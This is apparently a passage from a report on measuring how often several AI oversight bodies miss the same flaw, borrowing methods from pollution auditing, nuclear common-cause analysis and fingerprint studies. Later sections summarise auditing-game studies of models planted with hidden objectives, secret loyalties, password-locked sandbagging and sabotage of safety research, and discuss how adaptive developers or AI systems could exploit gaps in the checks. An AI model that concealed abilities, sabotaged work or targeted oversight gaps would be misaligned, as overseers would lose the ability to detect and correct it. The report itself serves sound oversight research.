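A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how far new rules can undo the effects of selection. After farmers sued over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, the state's High Court ordered outside audits of polluting plants, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the organization that supported the experiment. The plants hired and paid the auditors themselves. The court's safeguards limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while auditing a textile plant properly cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

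Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants. The new rules ran for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
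- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched these back-checks.

The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the researchers back-checked some of those plants too, so they could compare reports with measured pollution in both groups.

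Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they placed 73% of readings just below the limit, while the back-checks placed only 19% there. The new rules cut false reports by about 80%. If auditors never reported a violation where there was none, they missed about 65% of violations under the old rules and 14% under the new ones.

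Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported violations more often at the plants where the new rules applied, so better auditors do not explain the change.

Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network, puts the reduction at 28%. The worst polluters accounted for nearly all of it, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties, which gave the worst polluters the most reason to respond to more accurate reports. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was just over the limit, but in more than 70% where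 a reading was over ten times the limit.

The reforms came as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay mattered, but all the auditors under the new rules became eligible for it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on one another, because without back-checks an auditor could pass a generous fee back to the plant, and without random assignment a reputation for leniency would still win business.

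### How incentives change the shared fraction

Each plant in the Gujarat experiment had one auditor, so the experiment did not measure how often two auditors would miss the same violation. But the payment arrangement that encouraged false reports applied to every auditor in the market, which makes it a coupling factor. Two extreme assumptions show how much it could affect joint misses.

Suppose that some plants could get a false report from any auditor they hired, and that auditors at other plants missed 14% of violations through independent mistakes. For the overall miss rate to be 65%, about 59% of violations would have to occur at the first kind of plant. Two auditors hired under the old rules would then miss the same 60% of violations, with a β of 0.91. If each auditor instead decided independently whether to please the client, both would miss the same 0.65² = 42% of violations.

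Under either assumption, one auditor under the new rules, who missed 14%, would do much better than two under the old rules. Two auditors under the new rules would both miss only 2% if their mistakes were independent. The shared fraction of misses therefore depends partly on who chooses and pays the overseers, which a government can change. The six developers in the White House accord will hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants did.

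The reform also shows how easily a government can drop part of such a package. J-PAL reports that since 2015 the regulator's software has assigned auditors at random across the state. But 3ie found that by 2019 the regulator had still not introduced on-site back-checks, and its officials scrutinized the audit reports instead. An auditor and a plant that agreed on a false reading would therefore face less risk than they did in the experiment.

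### Probability against an opponent

Gujarat's auditors responded to their incentives consistently enough that averages could describe their behavior. Some security specialists doubt that probabilities mean much when an opponent acts deliberately.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, compare this doubt to an old argument about software. A program with a bug fails every time it receives the same input under the same conditions, so engineers used to say that its failures were not random. Its users still could not predict when that input would arrive. Similarly, an attacker may have a precise plan, but the defender does not know who will attack, when or how, and probability describes that uncertainty. Littlewood and Strigini concede that the probability estimates may be poor, since a single attack by a hostile government leaves almost no data, unlike vandalism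 by large crowds.

The value of a backup also depends on the threat. Their example is the 13 root servers that help computers find addresses on the internet. Putting the servers in different places makes it very unlikely that fires will destroy them all, and anyone who wants to damage all the buildings would have to do nearly 13 times the work. Separating them gives little protection against a software defect that all 13 share.

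For two detection systems, A and B, Littlewood and Strigini calculate the joint miss rate separately for each type of attack. If the systems miss attacks independently within each type, then

P(both miss) = sum over types of P(type) × (A's miss rate for that type) × (B's miss rate for that type).

Without that independence, the joint miss rate for a type still cannot exceed the lower of the two miss rates. This upper bound requires no estimate of dependence.

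The table applies the method to the earlier example, in which an evaluator tests behavior and an inspector reads training records. It adds faint flaws, which leave little trace in either the behavior or the records. All the numbers are invented.

| Type of flaw | Evaluator misses | Inspector misses | Both miss, if independent within the type | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral | 10% | 30% | 3% | 10% |
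| In the records | 30% | 10% | 3% | 10% |
| Faint | 80% | 80% | 64% | 80% |

If one flaw in ten is faint, the two bodies both miss 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 64% = 9.1% of flaws. That average is of little use if somebody can choose the type of flaw, because they would choose a faint one. Littlewood and Strigini note that attackers control the mix of attacks, and they want testers to report results by type. The rates for each type, 3% and 64%, may stay valid when the mix changes, but the 9.1% average will not.

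### The dispute over terrorism risk

Analysts at the US Department of Homeland Security faced a similar problem with terrorism. To estimate risk, they multiplied the probability of an attack by the probability that it would succeed and by its consequences. Ezell and colleagues defended this approach in 2010. They called the result, expected loss, a useful first indicator, and saw "no fundamental difference" between using current knowledge to estimate such probabilities for terrorism and for natural hazards.

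In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) argue that an attacker may react to the risk estimate. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking might avoid the top two because they are likely to be well defended, and the bottom two because they are likely to fail. The attacker would then choose the middle one, making the ranking wrong however skilled the experts were.

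Secrecy does not solve the problem, because the attacker can also do research. In another of their examples, attack A would succeed with probability 0.3 and attack B with probability 0.6, and a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for both. A defender using conventional analysis would expect attack B and spend the whole budget on it. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and switches to A when it would not, defending only against B saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives. Splitting the budget saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

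Past success rates can also mislead defenders about which attacks to prioritize. In a hypothetical record, 46% of type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B, but elite attackers had carried out most of the A attacks and ordinary ones nearly all the B attacks. Within each group of attackers, B succeeded about twice as often as A, so better defenses against A could push attackers toward B, the more effective option. Similarly, an evaluator's low miss rate might only mean that developers with easily found flaws tend to hire that evaluator.

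In their rejoinder, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) report that Ezell replied that the critics had merely "repackaged" limitations the 2010 paper had already identified. They argue that asking intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know may be worse than useless when the terrorists know things the analysts do not.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn, for example with a decision tree. They object to replacing the attacker's decision with a single number based on the defender's knowledge, and their examples on that point are convincing. Anyone estimating the joint miss rate for AI oversight should therefore state what the developer could find out about the checks.

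More information can sometimes deter the other side. If the attacker in the example could research both options, 28% of the time they would find that neither would work and would not attack. Likewise, a developer who knows that checks are thorough may decide that hiding a flaw is not worth the trouble. It is safer to tell developers how thorough the checks are than to tell them exactly what the checks leave out.

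### Separate failures and failure of the whole

Even careful tests of each overseer may not show how the group would fare against somebody who adapts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* distinguishes three quantities that people often confuse when they test the safeguards around a language model:

- shared weakness to separate attacks, where the same harmful behavior gets past each safeguard but each attempt targets only one of them;
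- failure on the same input, where a single attempt gets past both;
- failure of the whole stack, where somebody targets all the safeguards working together.

Suppose a developer could get either of two reviewers to approve a dangerous model by tailoring a report to that reviewer. The reviewers share this weakness, but they may seldom fail on the same report, because what reassures one alarms the other. Neither fact shows how often the developer could satisfy both with a report written for that purpose. Very few reports might satisfy both, or the developer might find one after a few drafts. If the reviewers work in sequence, the first may also change what the second sees.

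Shared weaknesses and failures on the same input therefore do not predict whether the whole stack will fail. Yang's comparison of fixed rules with an AI judge measured only how often both failed on the same input, so its low joint miss rate is good evidence about agents' ordinary mistakes, but not about an agent trying to avoid both checks.

### Models that allow for adaptation

A game model includes the choices of the overseen party. Suppose an institute has time for one thorough check before each release, on either hacking or chemistry, and gives the other a quick check. A thorough check misses 10% of flaws and a quick one misses 50%. If 80% of past flaws involved hacking, an institute that always checks hacking thoroughly should miss 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%. But a developer who knows this may neglect its own work on chemistry, where the institute misses half the flaws. If the institute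 instead chooses between the two at random, with equal odds, and keeps the choice secret, it misses 30% whichever area the developer neglects. Gujarat's back-checks used the same principle, since auditors knew how often the visits happened but not which readings the colleges would repeat.

Random checks are a poor choice if the developer does not react, because 30% is worse than 18%. The reliability of a game model therefore depends on how accurate its assumptions are about what the other side wants and knows.

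A worst-case bound needs fewer assumptions. Brown and Cox recommend listing the probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, then choosing the action whose worst expected result is least bad. In the example with faint flaws, the worst joint miss rate is 64%, or 80% without independence. The method becomes useless if the analyst sets no limits on what the other side can do. Some flaw probably exists that every overseer would miss, so the bound would be 100% for any group of overseers, good or bad.

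A conditional estimate has a separate value for each stated level of adaptation. For the same evaluator and inspector, the level could be the share of flaws that are faint.

| Share of flaws that are faint | Both bodies miss |
|---|---|
| 10%, with no adaptation | 9% |
| 30% | 21% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 100% | 64% |

Readers who disagree about how far developers would go can use different rows of such a table, but it could quickly go out of date if AI systems do the adapting. Jackson and colleagues note that existing methods for quantifying cyber risk assume that attackers are human and have fairly stable characteristics.

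The beta-factor and alpha-factor models still fit misses that nobody plans or exploits, such as a tester's mistake, a broken tool or an unnoticed error in a shared answer key. They can also describe steady pressure on many overseers, as in Gujarat, until the rules change and analysts have to estimate the parameters again. They do not fit cases where a developer hides one serious flaw or an AI model conceals an ability from every test. Those cases belong in the fault tree as named events, with results reported both with and without them. An ordinary defect can also become one of these events, for example when a developer notices an error in the shared answer key and does not report it.

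## The data an estimate would need

Estimating a beta factor for ordinary misses requires records of individual cases that are more detailed than what overseers now publish. The table shows an invented example of one entry.

| What to record | Invented example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous flaw, with proof that it existed | The model could write working malware for a common router, as a customer showed in June | Without proof, a body's silence may have been correct |
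| The bodies that had a fair chance to find it | The safety team and the institute, but not the evaluator, which never got the final version | Lack of access is not a miss |
| Each body's verdict before it saw the others' | Both cleared the model in sealed reports | Otherwise a copied verdict looks like a second opinion |
| Dates | Access on April 2, verdicts on April 20 and 24, release on May 1 | A report that comes after the harm counts as a miss |
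| The cause of each miss | Both ran a test that left out routers, and nobody had reviewed what the test covered | β counts only misses with a shared cause |

The record also has to include flaws that one or more of the bodies caught, because calculating a miss rate requires the total number of flaws they could have caught.

The cause is the hardest part to record. NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) says that plants' failure reports often leave out the root cause, and it warns against describing a fault too narrowly. In one of its examples, poor control of procedures leaves a switch set incorrectly, which disables a valve. The same poor control could disable an identical valve through badly installed packing, so checking the second valve's switch does not rule out a shared cause. In the invented entry, "no routers in the test" would also be too narrow,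 because the lack of any review could have left a different gap in each body's next test.

### Turning a case into numbers

Reports often leave it unclear whether two failures had the same cause. Analysts handle this with an impact vector, which lists how much of an event counts as no failures, one failure, two failures and so on.

The NRC's 2007 coding manual gives an example in which two units failed and the analyst is 60% confident that they shared a cause. If they did, the event was one double failure, or [0, 0, 1]. If not, it was two single failures, each [0, 1, 0]. The average is

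0.6 × [0, 0, 1] + 0.4 × [0, 1, 0] + 0.4 × [0, 1, 0] = [0, 0.8, 0.6].

The case therefore adds 0.8 to the count of single failures and 0.6 to the count of double failures. The total exceeds one because the second reading involves two events.

The same method completes an earlier example, in which one body missed an ability, another badly understated it (counted as half a miss), and the analyst gave a shared cause a weight of 0.5. With a shared cause, the vector is [0, 0.5, 0.5]. With separate causes, it is [0, 1, 0] for the first body and [0.5, 0.5, 0] for the second. Weighting all three vectors by 0.5 and adding them gives [0.25, 1, 0.25]. The case still counts as a quarter of a joint miss, but it also counts as one miss by a single body. Leaving out that miss would make the bodies look more dependent than the evidence suggests.

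Analysts also give less weight to failures that happened far apart in time, using a timing factor of 1, 0.5, 0.1 or 0. Failures by overseers that examined the same version of a model before the same release would get a 1.

Specialists disagree about whether to keep a case in the data after somebody has fixed the problem. Some would delete it because it should not happen again. Others would keep it as a sample of a wider class of failures, and point out that fixes can introduce new faults. The NRC's compromise is to multiply the vector by two factors, one for defenses against the root cause and one for defenses against the coupling. Each factor is 1 if the defenses are no better than before, 0.5 if they are moderately better, 0.1 if they are much better and 0 if they are complete. If two overseers moderately improve the chemistry test they share, an old joint miss counts for half. If one of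 them also writes a partly different test of its own, the miss might count for a quarter.

### Combining cases with a prior

Analysts add up the vectors and combine the totals with a prior. For a pair of units,

α₂ = (a₂ + n₂) / (a₁ + a₂ + n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the totals of single and double failures, and a₁ and a₂ are the prior's equivalent counts. In the current American prior, a₁ is 22.4 and a₂ is 0.469.

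For electric pumps that failed to start between 2006 and 2020, Ma and Kvarfordt had four common-cause events and about 340 independent failures. Many common-cause events count only in part, and analysts also rescale the counts to the size of group they are studying. For pairs, the pump record came to n₂ = 1.35 and n₁ = 144.9. The estimate therefore fell from the prior's 0.0205 to

1.82 / 169.1 = 0.0108.

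With less evidence, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models* (Rowlands and El-Shanawany, 2014) works through a hypothetical group of four units with 11 single failures, two double failures, one triple failure and no failures of all four. It uses a flat prior, which adds one to each count, so the estimated share of events that disable all four units is 1/18, or 5.6%. The American prior for groups of four would give about 0.2% from the same 14 events. An estimate for AI overseers based on so few cases should show the results under several priors.

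### How much evidence nuclear analysts have

American nuclear analysts have far more data than anyone studying AI oversight, but it comes from about 100 reactors over 24 years. The table uses Ma and Kvarfordt's counts. An event is complete if every unit in the group fully failed at about the same time from a clearly shared cause.

| Period | Common-cause events | Per year | Complete events |
|---|---|---|---|
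| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 |
| 2017–2020 | 13 | 3.3 | 2 |
| Total | 405 | 16.9 | 69 |

Independent failures are much more common than common-cause failures. Ma and colleagues reproduce data on equipment that failed when called on, such as pumps that did not start, with 107 common-cause events and about 3,599 independent failures from 1997 to 2015.

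The decline is good for safety but makes estimation harder. Ma and Kvarfordt dropped many of their narrower categories because 15 years of records showed no common-cause events and at most one independent failure in each. The next update, planned for 2026, will cover 2011–2025 and so exclude several years with more events. Ma and colleagues suggest that analysts may need a new method to get meaningful estimates.

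Older data would provide more events, but those events would describe plants as they used to be. The analysts have moved the start of their data forward from 1985 to 1991, then to 1997, and now to 2006. Evidence about AI oversight would go out of date much faster, since a case from 2024 involves models and tests that few overseers still use.

### Misses that nobody noticed

No record can list the flaws that every oversight body missed and nobody has found since. Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals when they cannot catch them all, gives a first estimate of the number of these flaws.

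Suppose one body finds 20 flaws in a model and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second body found 10 of the first body's 20, so it seems to catch about half of all flaws. If its 15 are half of the total, there are 30:

total ≈ 20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together the bodies found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 5 unseen. The estimate is rough because there are so few cases. If the bodies had shared 8 flaws instead of 10, the estimated total would be about 38, with 10 or 11 unseen.

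More seriously, the method assumes the bodies find flaws independently. The 5 unseen flaws are a sixth of the total, which is the product of the two bodies' miss rates, one third and one half. An analyst who used this result to measure dependence between the bodies would always find none.

If the bodies tend to find the same flaws, their findings overlap more than they would if the bodies were independent, and the estimated total is too low. In the earlier example of easy and hard flaws, 900 of the 1,000 flaws are easy, and each body finds 90% of those. Neither body can detect the other 100. Each body finds 810 flaws, and 729 of these are found by both, so the estimated total is 810 × 810 / 729 = 900, which leaves out all 100 hard flaws. Together the bodies find 891 flaws, so the method estimates that 9 remain unseen, when the true number is 109.

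A third body would let analysts estimate some of the dependence between pairs, but they would still have to assume something about the flaws all three miss. If the bodies tend to find the same flaws, the capture–recapture estimate is therefore best read as a minimum. The method also requires the bodies to agree on when two findings are the same flaw.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose that at least one body caught each flaw in a record of n cases. If the true joint miss rate is p, the probability of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%, which is about 3/n.

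| Claim about the joint miss rate | Cases needed with no joint miss |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single joint miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a claim of 1% would then need some 470 cases.

Measuring dependence also takes many cases. If two bodies each miss 20% of flaws and both miss the same 8 out of 100, the 95% interval for the rate of joint misses runs from about 3.5% to 15%. That includes both the 4% expected if their misses were independent and the 11% expected with a β of 0.5. With 32 joint misses in 400 cases, the interval narrows to about 5.5–11%, which rules out independence.

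These figures depend on the cases being separate and typical of the flaws that matter. Three hundred rewordings of one trick for getting past a model's safeguards might provide little more evidence than a single case.

### Substitutes for failure data

Engineers who lack failure records can estimate β by scoring a system's defenses. Britain's gas-cooled reactors are few and contain many unique parts, so their analysts have used a scoring system called the Unified Partial Method. It has eight categories:

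- redundancy and diversity;
- separation;
- environmental testing;
- analysis;
- understanding;
- safety culture;
- operator interaction;
- environmental control.

The analyst needs to understand the system but does not need any record of its failures.

The method has had little validation. According to Rowlands and El-Shanawany, the weights came from analysis of electrical systems and discussions with engineers, so they have little basis in operating experience. One comparison found that the method gave significantly higher common-cause probabilities than plant data did. Another, based mainly on emergency diesel generators, suggested that three of the weights might need adjusting. The reactors' operator, EDF Energy, commissioned a study of alpha factors as a replacement, but the reactors' own records were too sparse. In preliminary results, the estimated share of events involving three or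 more units was zero.

IEC 61508-6, part of an international standard for electronic safety systems, contains similar scoring tables. Engineers award points for measures such as separating cables, using different technologies and training staff, then convert the total into a β. For a pair of channels, β is between 0.5% and 10%. These points also rest on engineering judgment. Even if the tables were accurate for electronics, they would not suit AI overseers, because they cannot produce a β as high as the 50% suggested by the study of nine AI judges.

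In structured expert elicitation, analysts ask specialists individually for a best guess and a range, test them on questions with known answers, and often give more weight to those who do well. In past studies, this weighting has usually improved on a simple average, though by less on questions that were not used to set the weights. For AI oversight, few suitable test questions exist because nobody has published how often real overseers miss the same problem. Many of the specialists also work for those overseers or read the same research, so they could share the blind spots they are supposed to estimate.

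Scores could still help a government decide which pair of overseers to examine first, but they should not go into the formula as a measured β.

### What AI sources offer in late 2026

Public incident databases record flaws that caused harm, so they leave out nearly every flaw that an overseer caught in time. Suppose two bodies miss the same 80 of 1,000 flaws, and 20 of those 80 cause public harm. A database of the harmful cases would contain only those 20. Every entry would be a joint miss whether β was 0.02 or 0.8, so the database can't be used to estimate β.

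The most useful cases for measuring dependence are near misses, in which one body overlooked a flaw and another caught it. Wei and Heim include near misses in their definition of an incident, but found that existing databases often lack the information needed to learn from events. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database, one of the best known, come from civil society and would seldom see an overseer's private verdict.

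Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, made the most systematic attempt to connect such incidents to oversight rules. They selected 480 incidents from 2020–2026 from that database, then used software to search the reports for signs that developers had met nine requirements drawn from the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary American framework. Internal monitoring had uncovered only 24 of the incidents, and outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers had found the other 456.

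Internal monitoring may miss fewer than 95% of problems, since companies can fix what they find before the public hears of it, as Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge. The study also reports that 87.5% of the internally detected incidents at least partly met the AI Act's monitoring requirement, against 5.3% of the others. Part of this gap results from the study's method, which used the way an incident came to light as one criterion for judging whether monitoring existed.

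In 47 of the incidents, or 9.8%, the developer appeared to break at least two of the three sets of rules. This result looks more like a joint miss rate, but it counts sets of rules broken rather than overseers that missed a problem, and the study did not establish whether any body had examined the system beforehand. The study period also begins four years before the EU adopted the AI Act, so some developers could not have been breaking it. Data protection law applied to 219 incidents, but the reports contained enough evidence to classify only 7.8% of them.

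Mandatory reports should contain better evidence. Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions with reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025: China, the EU, California and South Korea. But the mandates cover different things, and China's 2023 rule concerns illegal content. Even with a full account of an incident, analysts would still need each overseer's earlier verdict to make the estimate.

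Direct tests of oversight come closer to the required record. METR reported one in October 2026 on the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents, but that test covered only one overseer.

### Pooling records in confidence

No single developer or institute is likely to collect hundreds of cases, so overseers would have to share them. The International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) shows how competitors and governments can do this. Countries that contribute records from their own plants get access to other countries' records, while the public reports describe general lessons but not the underlying data. Rowlands and El-Shanawany note that analysts can calculate alpha factors from the exchange's impact vectors.

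An AI exchange could work in the same way. Each body would deposit a sealed verdict before a release, and the exchange would open the verdicts once every body had finished. If a flaw were found later, coders would ask each body that missed it why. Confidentiality would matter even more than it does for pumps, because a developer who saw the pooled misses could learn which flaws none of the bodies catch.

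The host should probably not be a regulator. Airline staff trust NASA with safety reports partly because it can keep their names secret and offer some protection from liability. Access to information also attracts participants. Wei and Heim observe that companies are more willing to join American transport accident investigations because they can learn what the investigators find.

Even a well-run exchange would collect cases slowly. If overseers confirmed 60 dangerous flaws a year across all developers, they would need five years without a joint miss to support a claim that the joint miss rate is below 1%, and by then the earliest cases would involve obsolete models. Planting known flaws could supply cases much faster.

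## Testing auditors with planted flaws

Organizers can plant known flaws, called seeded flaws, to test whether auditors find them, rather than wait for confirmed cases. Because the organizers know which flaws they planted, their record includes those that every auditor missed.

Without planted flaws, testers don't know in advance what there is to find. Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, and found no confirmed case. The models may not have sabotaged anything, or the testers may have missed sabotage that did occur.

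### Software, fingerprints and steel

Software engineers have long used error seeding to estimate how many bugs their tests miss. Suppose a team plants 20 bugs, and testers find 16 of them along with 40 genuine ones. The testers caught 80% of the planted bugs, so the program probably had about 50 genuine bugs, of which 10 remain. This works only if the planted bugs are as hard to find as the genuine ones.

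Researchers can test fingerprint examiners on pairs of prints when the researchers already know the source of each print. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners on pairs they had judged about seven months earlier, without telling them that the pairs were repeats. The first time, these examiners had wrongly ruled out 8.8% of true matches. On the retest, they repeated 30% of those errors. In the first test, which had 169 examiners, no two made the same false match, but they often wrongly ruled out the same true match.

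Nuclear engineers have tested inspectors on deliberately flawed steel. Crutzen's *The major results of the PISCII Round Robin test* describes a trial in which 50 teams from 15 countries searched four steel assemblies for 120 defects, most of them artificial. The organizers then cut the steel open to check their findings. Smooth cracks with sharp edges, the type closest to real fatigue cracks, were the hardest to find and judge. Two ultrasonic probes set at different angles did almost as well together as a larger set, because each worked well on defects that the other handled poorly. More probes would have improved the results by a few percent but also led inspectors to reject sound steel.

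### AI auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in an AI model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit errors in how it was scored during training. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). But four results on one flaw cannot show how often teams miss the same flaws.

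AuditBench includes many more planted flaws, but uses an AI agent instead of human teams to find them. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and was trained not to confess it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run. It identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and 58.0% with the best tool. Tools that read a model's internal activity helped on some models but did worse overall than the best tools that only prompted the model.

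The average success rate doesn't show how well two approaches complement each other. Giving the agent summaries of tests by Anthropic's Petri framework lowered its overall success rate to 30.9%. But the agent found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, while its success on a behavior concerning animal welfare fell from 60 runs to 37. If runs on the same behavior miss independently, two basic runs would both miss a behavior 27% of the time, averaged over these two behaviors, compared with 15% for a basic run and a Petri run.

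A game at UK AISI also tested for false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team of three or four people examine five models. Two of the models performed below their true ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but two of those had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

The team first had 160 person-hours and could read the models' answers and internal activity but not train them. It classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three harmless models and recommended Cedar, one of the two underperformers, as the only model fit to deploy. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. It caught Cedar but no longer flagged the other underperformer.

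In UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (Taylor et al.), training on a single correct answer restored the hidden ability in every case, but it also improved some harmless models. The paper notes that the promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get. It gives no detection rate because one team and ten models, five of them from a practice game, are too few to estimate one.

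The closest thing to data on joint misses comes from *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026). A researcher carried out AI safety projects honestly and then sabotaged new versions of them, which produced 10 clean records and 12 sabotaged ones with 33 planted flaws. Twenty-five people did 104 audits of 90 minutes each, three to six per record. They could see the full record, use AI assistants and run their own experiments.

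The auditors had 155 chances to identify a flaw. They fully identified it 17% of the time, partly identified it 9% of the time and missed it 74% of the time. Of the 33 flaws, 16 (48%) were missed by every auditor who looked for them. That share would have been about a quarter if the misses had been independent and every flaw equally hard to identify.

Some flaws were probably harder to find than others, but most of the auditors also received the same two AI-written audits of each record. In one record, these audits pointed to one of the three major flaws. All five auditors identified that flaw at least partly, and none identified the other two.

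Newer AI models did somewhat better than the people, although the models could not run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the flaws on average. Human and AI auditors also found different flaws. There were 19 flaws that no human fully identified, and adding the AI reports reduced that number to 13, assuming somebody could pick the correct diagnoses out of all the wrong ones.

### An exercise for several overseers

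None of these studies compared real oversight bodies on the same set of flaws. An exercise that did could follow these rules:

- Several teams build altered models, each with one flaw, across hazards such as hacking, chemical weapons, hidden loyalties and deliberate underperformance.
- About a third of the models are clean controls, some with harmless oddities.
- Every body examines every model, with hours and access fixed in advance.
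- The bodies work separately, and each verdict must name the flaw.
- The verdicts stay sealed, and nobody learns the answers, until the last body has finished.

Auditing bodies must name the planted flaw, because otherwise an auditor that flagged every model would get a perfect score. Shenoy and colleagues' auditors put the probability of sabotage at 50% or higher in 30 of 55 audits of sabotaged records, but also in 17 of 49 audits of clean ones.

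Evidence from forensic science supports the seal. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* cites a European study of firearms casework in which a second examiner checked the first one's conclusion. The odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion.

The number of flawed models needed depends on what the exercise is meant to show. Suppose the organizers want to distinguish a joint miss rate of 2% from one of 10%. They set a maximum number of joint misses and accept a group of auditors that stays within it. Under the limits below, a group with a true rate of 10% has at most a 5% chance of passing.

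| Flawed models | Joint misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 10% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 88% |
| 89 | 4 | 5.0% | 97% |

About 60 flawed models would therefore be a reasonable minimum, though too few to support separate conclusions about each hazard. With 15 models for one hazard and no joint misses, the joint miss rate for that hazard could still be as high as 18%.

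The UK game allowed 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 per model. At that pace, each body would need about 4,400 hours to audit 61 flawed models and 30 clean ones, more than two years of one person's time. Audits of 90 minutes would take only 137 hours in total, but rushed auditors might miss most of the flaws, as they did in Shenoy and colleagues' study.

### Three auditors and 40 flaws

This invented result comes from a smaller exercise in which auditors A and B test the models' behavior and use the same AI grader, while auditor C reads training records.

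| Missed by | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 22 |
| A only | 2 |
| B only | 2 |
| C only | 5 |
| A and B only | 4 |
| A and C only | 1 |
| B and C only | 1 |
| All three | 3 |

Each auditor missed 10 of the 40 flaws, or 25%, so their individual records are identical. The correlation between two auditors' misses is

φ = (share both miss − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are their miss rates. A and B both missed 7 flaws, or 17.5%, so φ = (0.175 − 0.0625) / 0.1875 = 0.6.

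| Pair | Flaws both missed | Expected if independent | φ | Flaws the third auditor adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 4 (C) |
| A and C | 4 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 1 (B) |
| B and C | 4 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 1 (A) |

C adds four times as much to this group as A or B, although it is no better on its own. A government that could afford only two of the three should keep C and either A or B.

Two independent auditors with these miss rates would share seven or more misses in fewer than 1 in 1,000 exercises, and four or more in about 1 in 5. The results are therefore strong evidence that A's and B's misses are related, but they leave open whether C's are related to either. All three auditors missed the same 3 of the 40 flaws, or 7.5% (about 1.9 multiplication-equivalent layers). The 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 20%, so 40 flaws are too few to distinguish a true shared miss rate of 2% from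 one of 10%.

When two overseers have different miss rates, φ cannot reach 1, and Yang reports it alongside its maximum possible value. For the earlier pair of overseers, which miss 5% and 35% of cases, φ is at most 0.31. A φ of 0.3 would therefore mean that the weaker overseer also misses almost every case the stronger one misses.

The clean controls show how often C raises false alarms. Suppose C wrongly flagged 4 of 20 clean models. If 50 of every 1,000 real models are flawed, adding C to A and B would catch about 5 more flaws per 1,000 models but could add up to 190 false alarms. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* recommends that audit reports give a false-flag rate wherever somebody has measured the auditor's performance.

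A φ of 0.6 could come from the shared grader or from flaws that are hard for any behavioral test to detect. To test whether the grader contributes, organizers could have A and B use the same grader on a random half of the models and different graders on the other half. If A and B missed many more flaws together when they shared a grader, the grader would be at least partly responsible. Splitting the models would require a larger exercise.

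### How well planted flaws represent real ones

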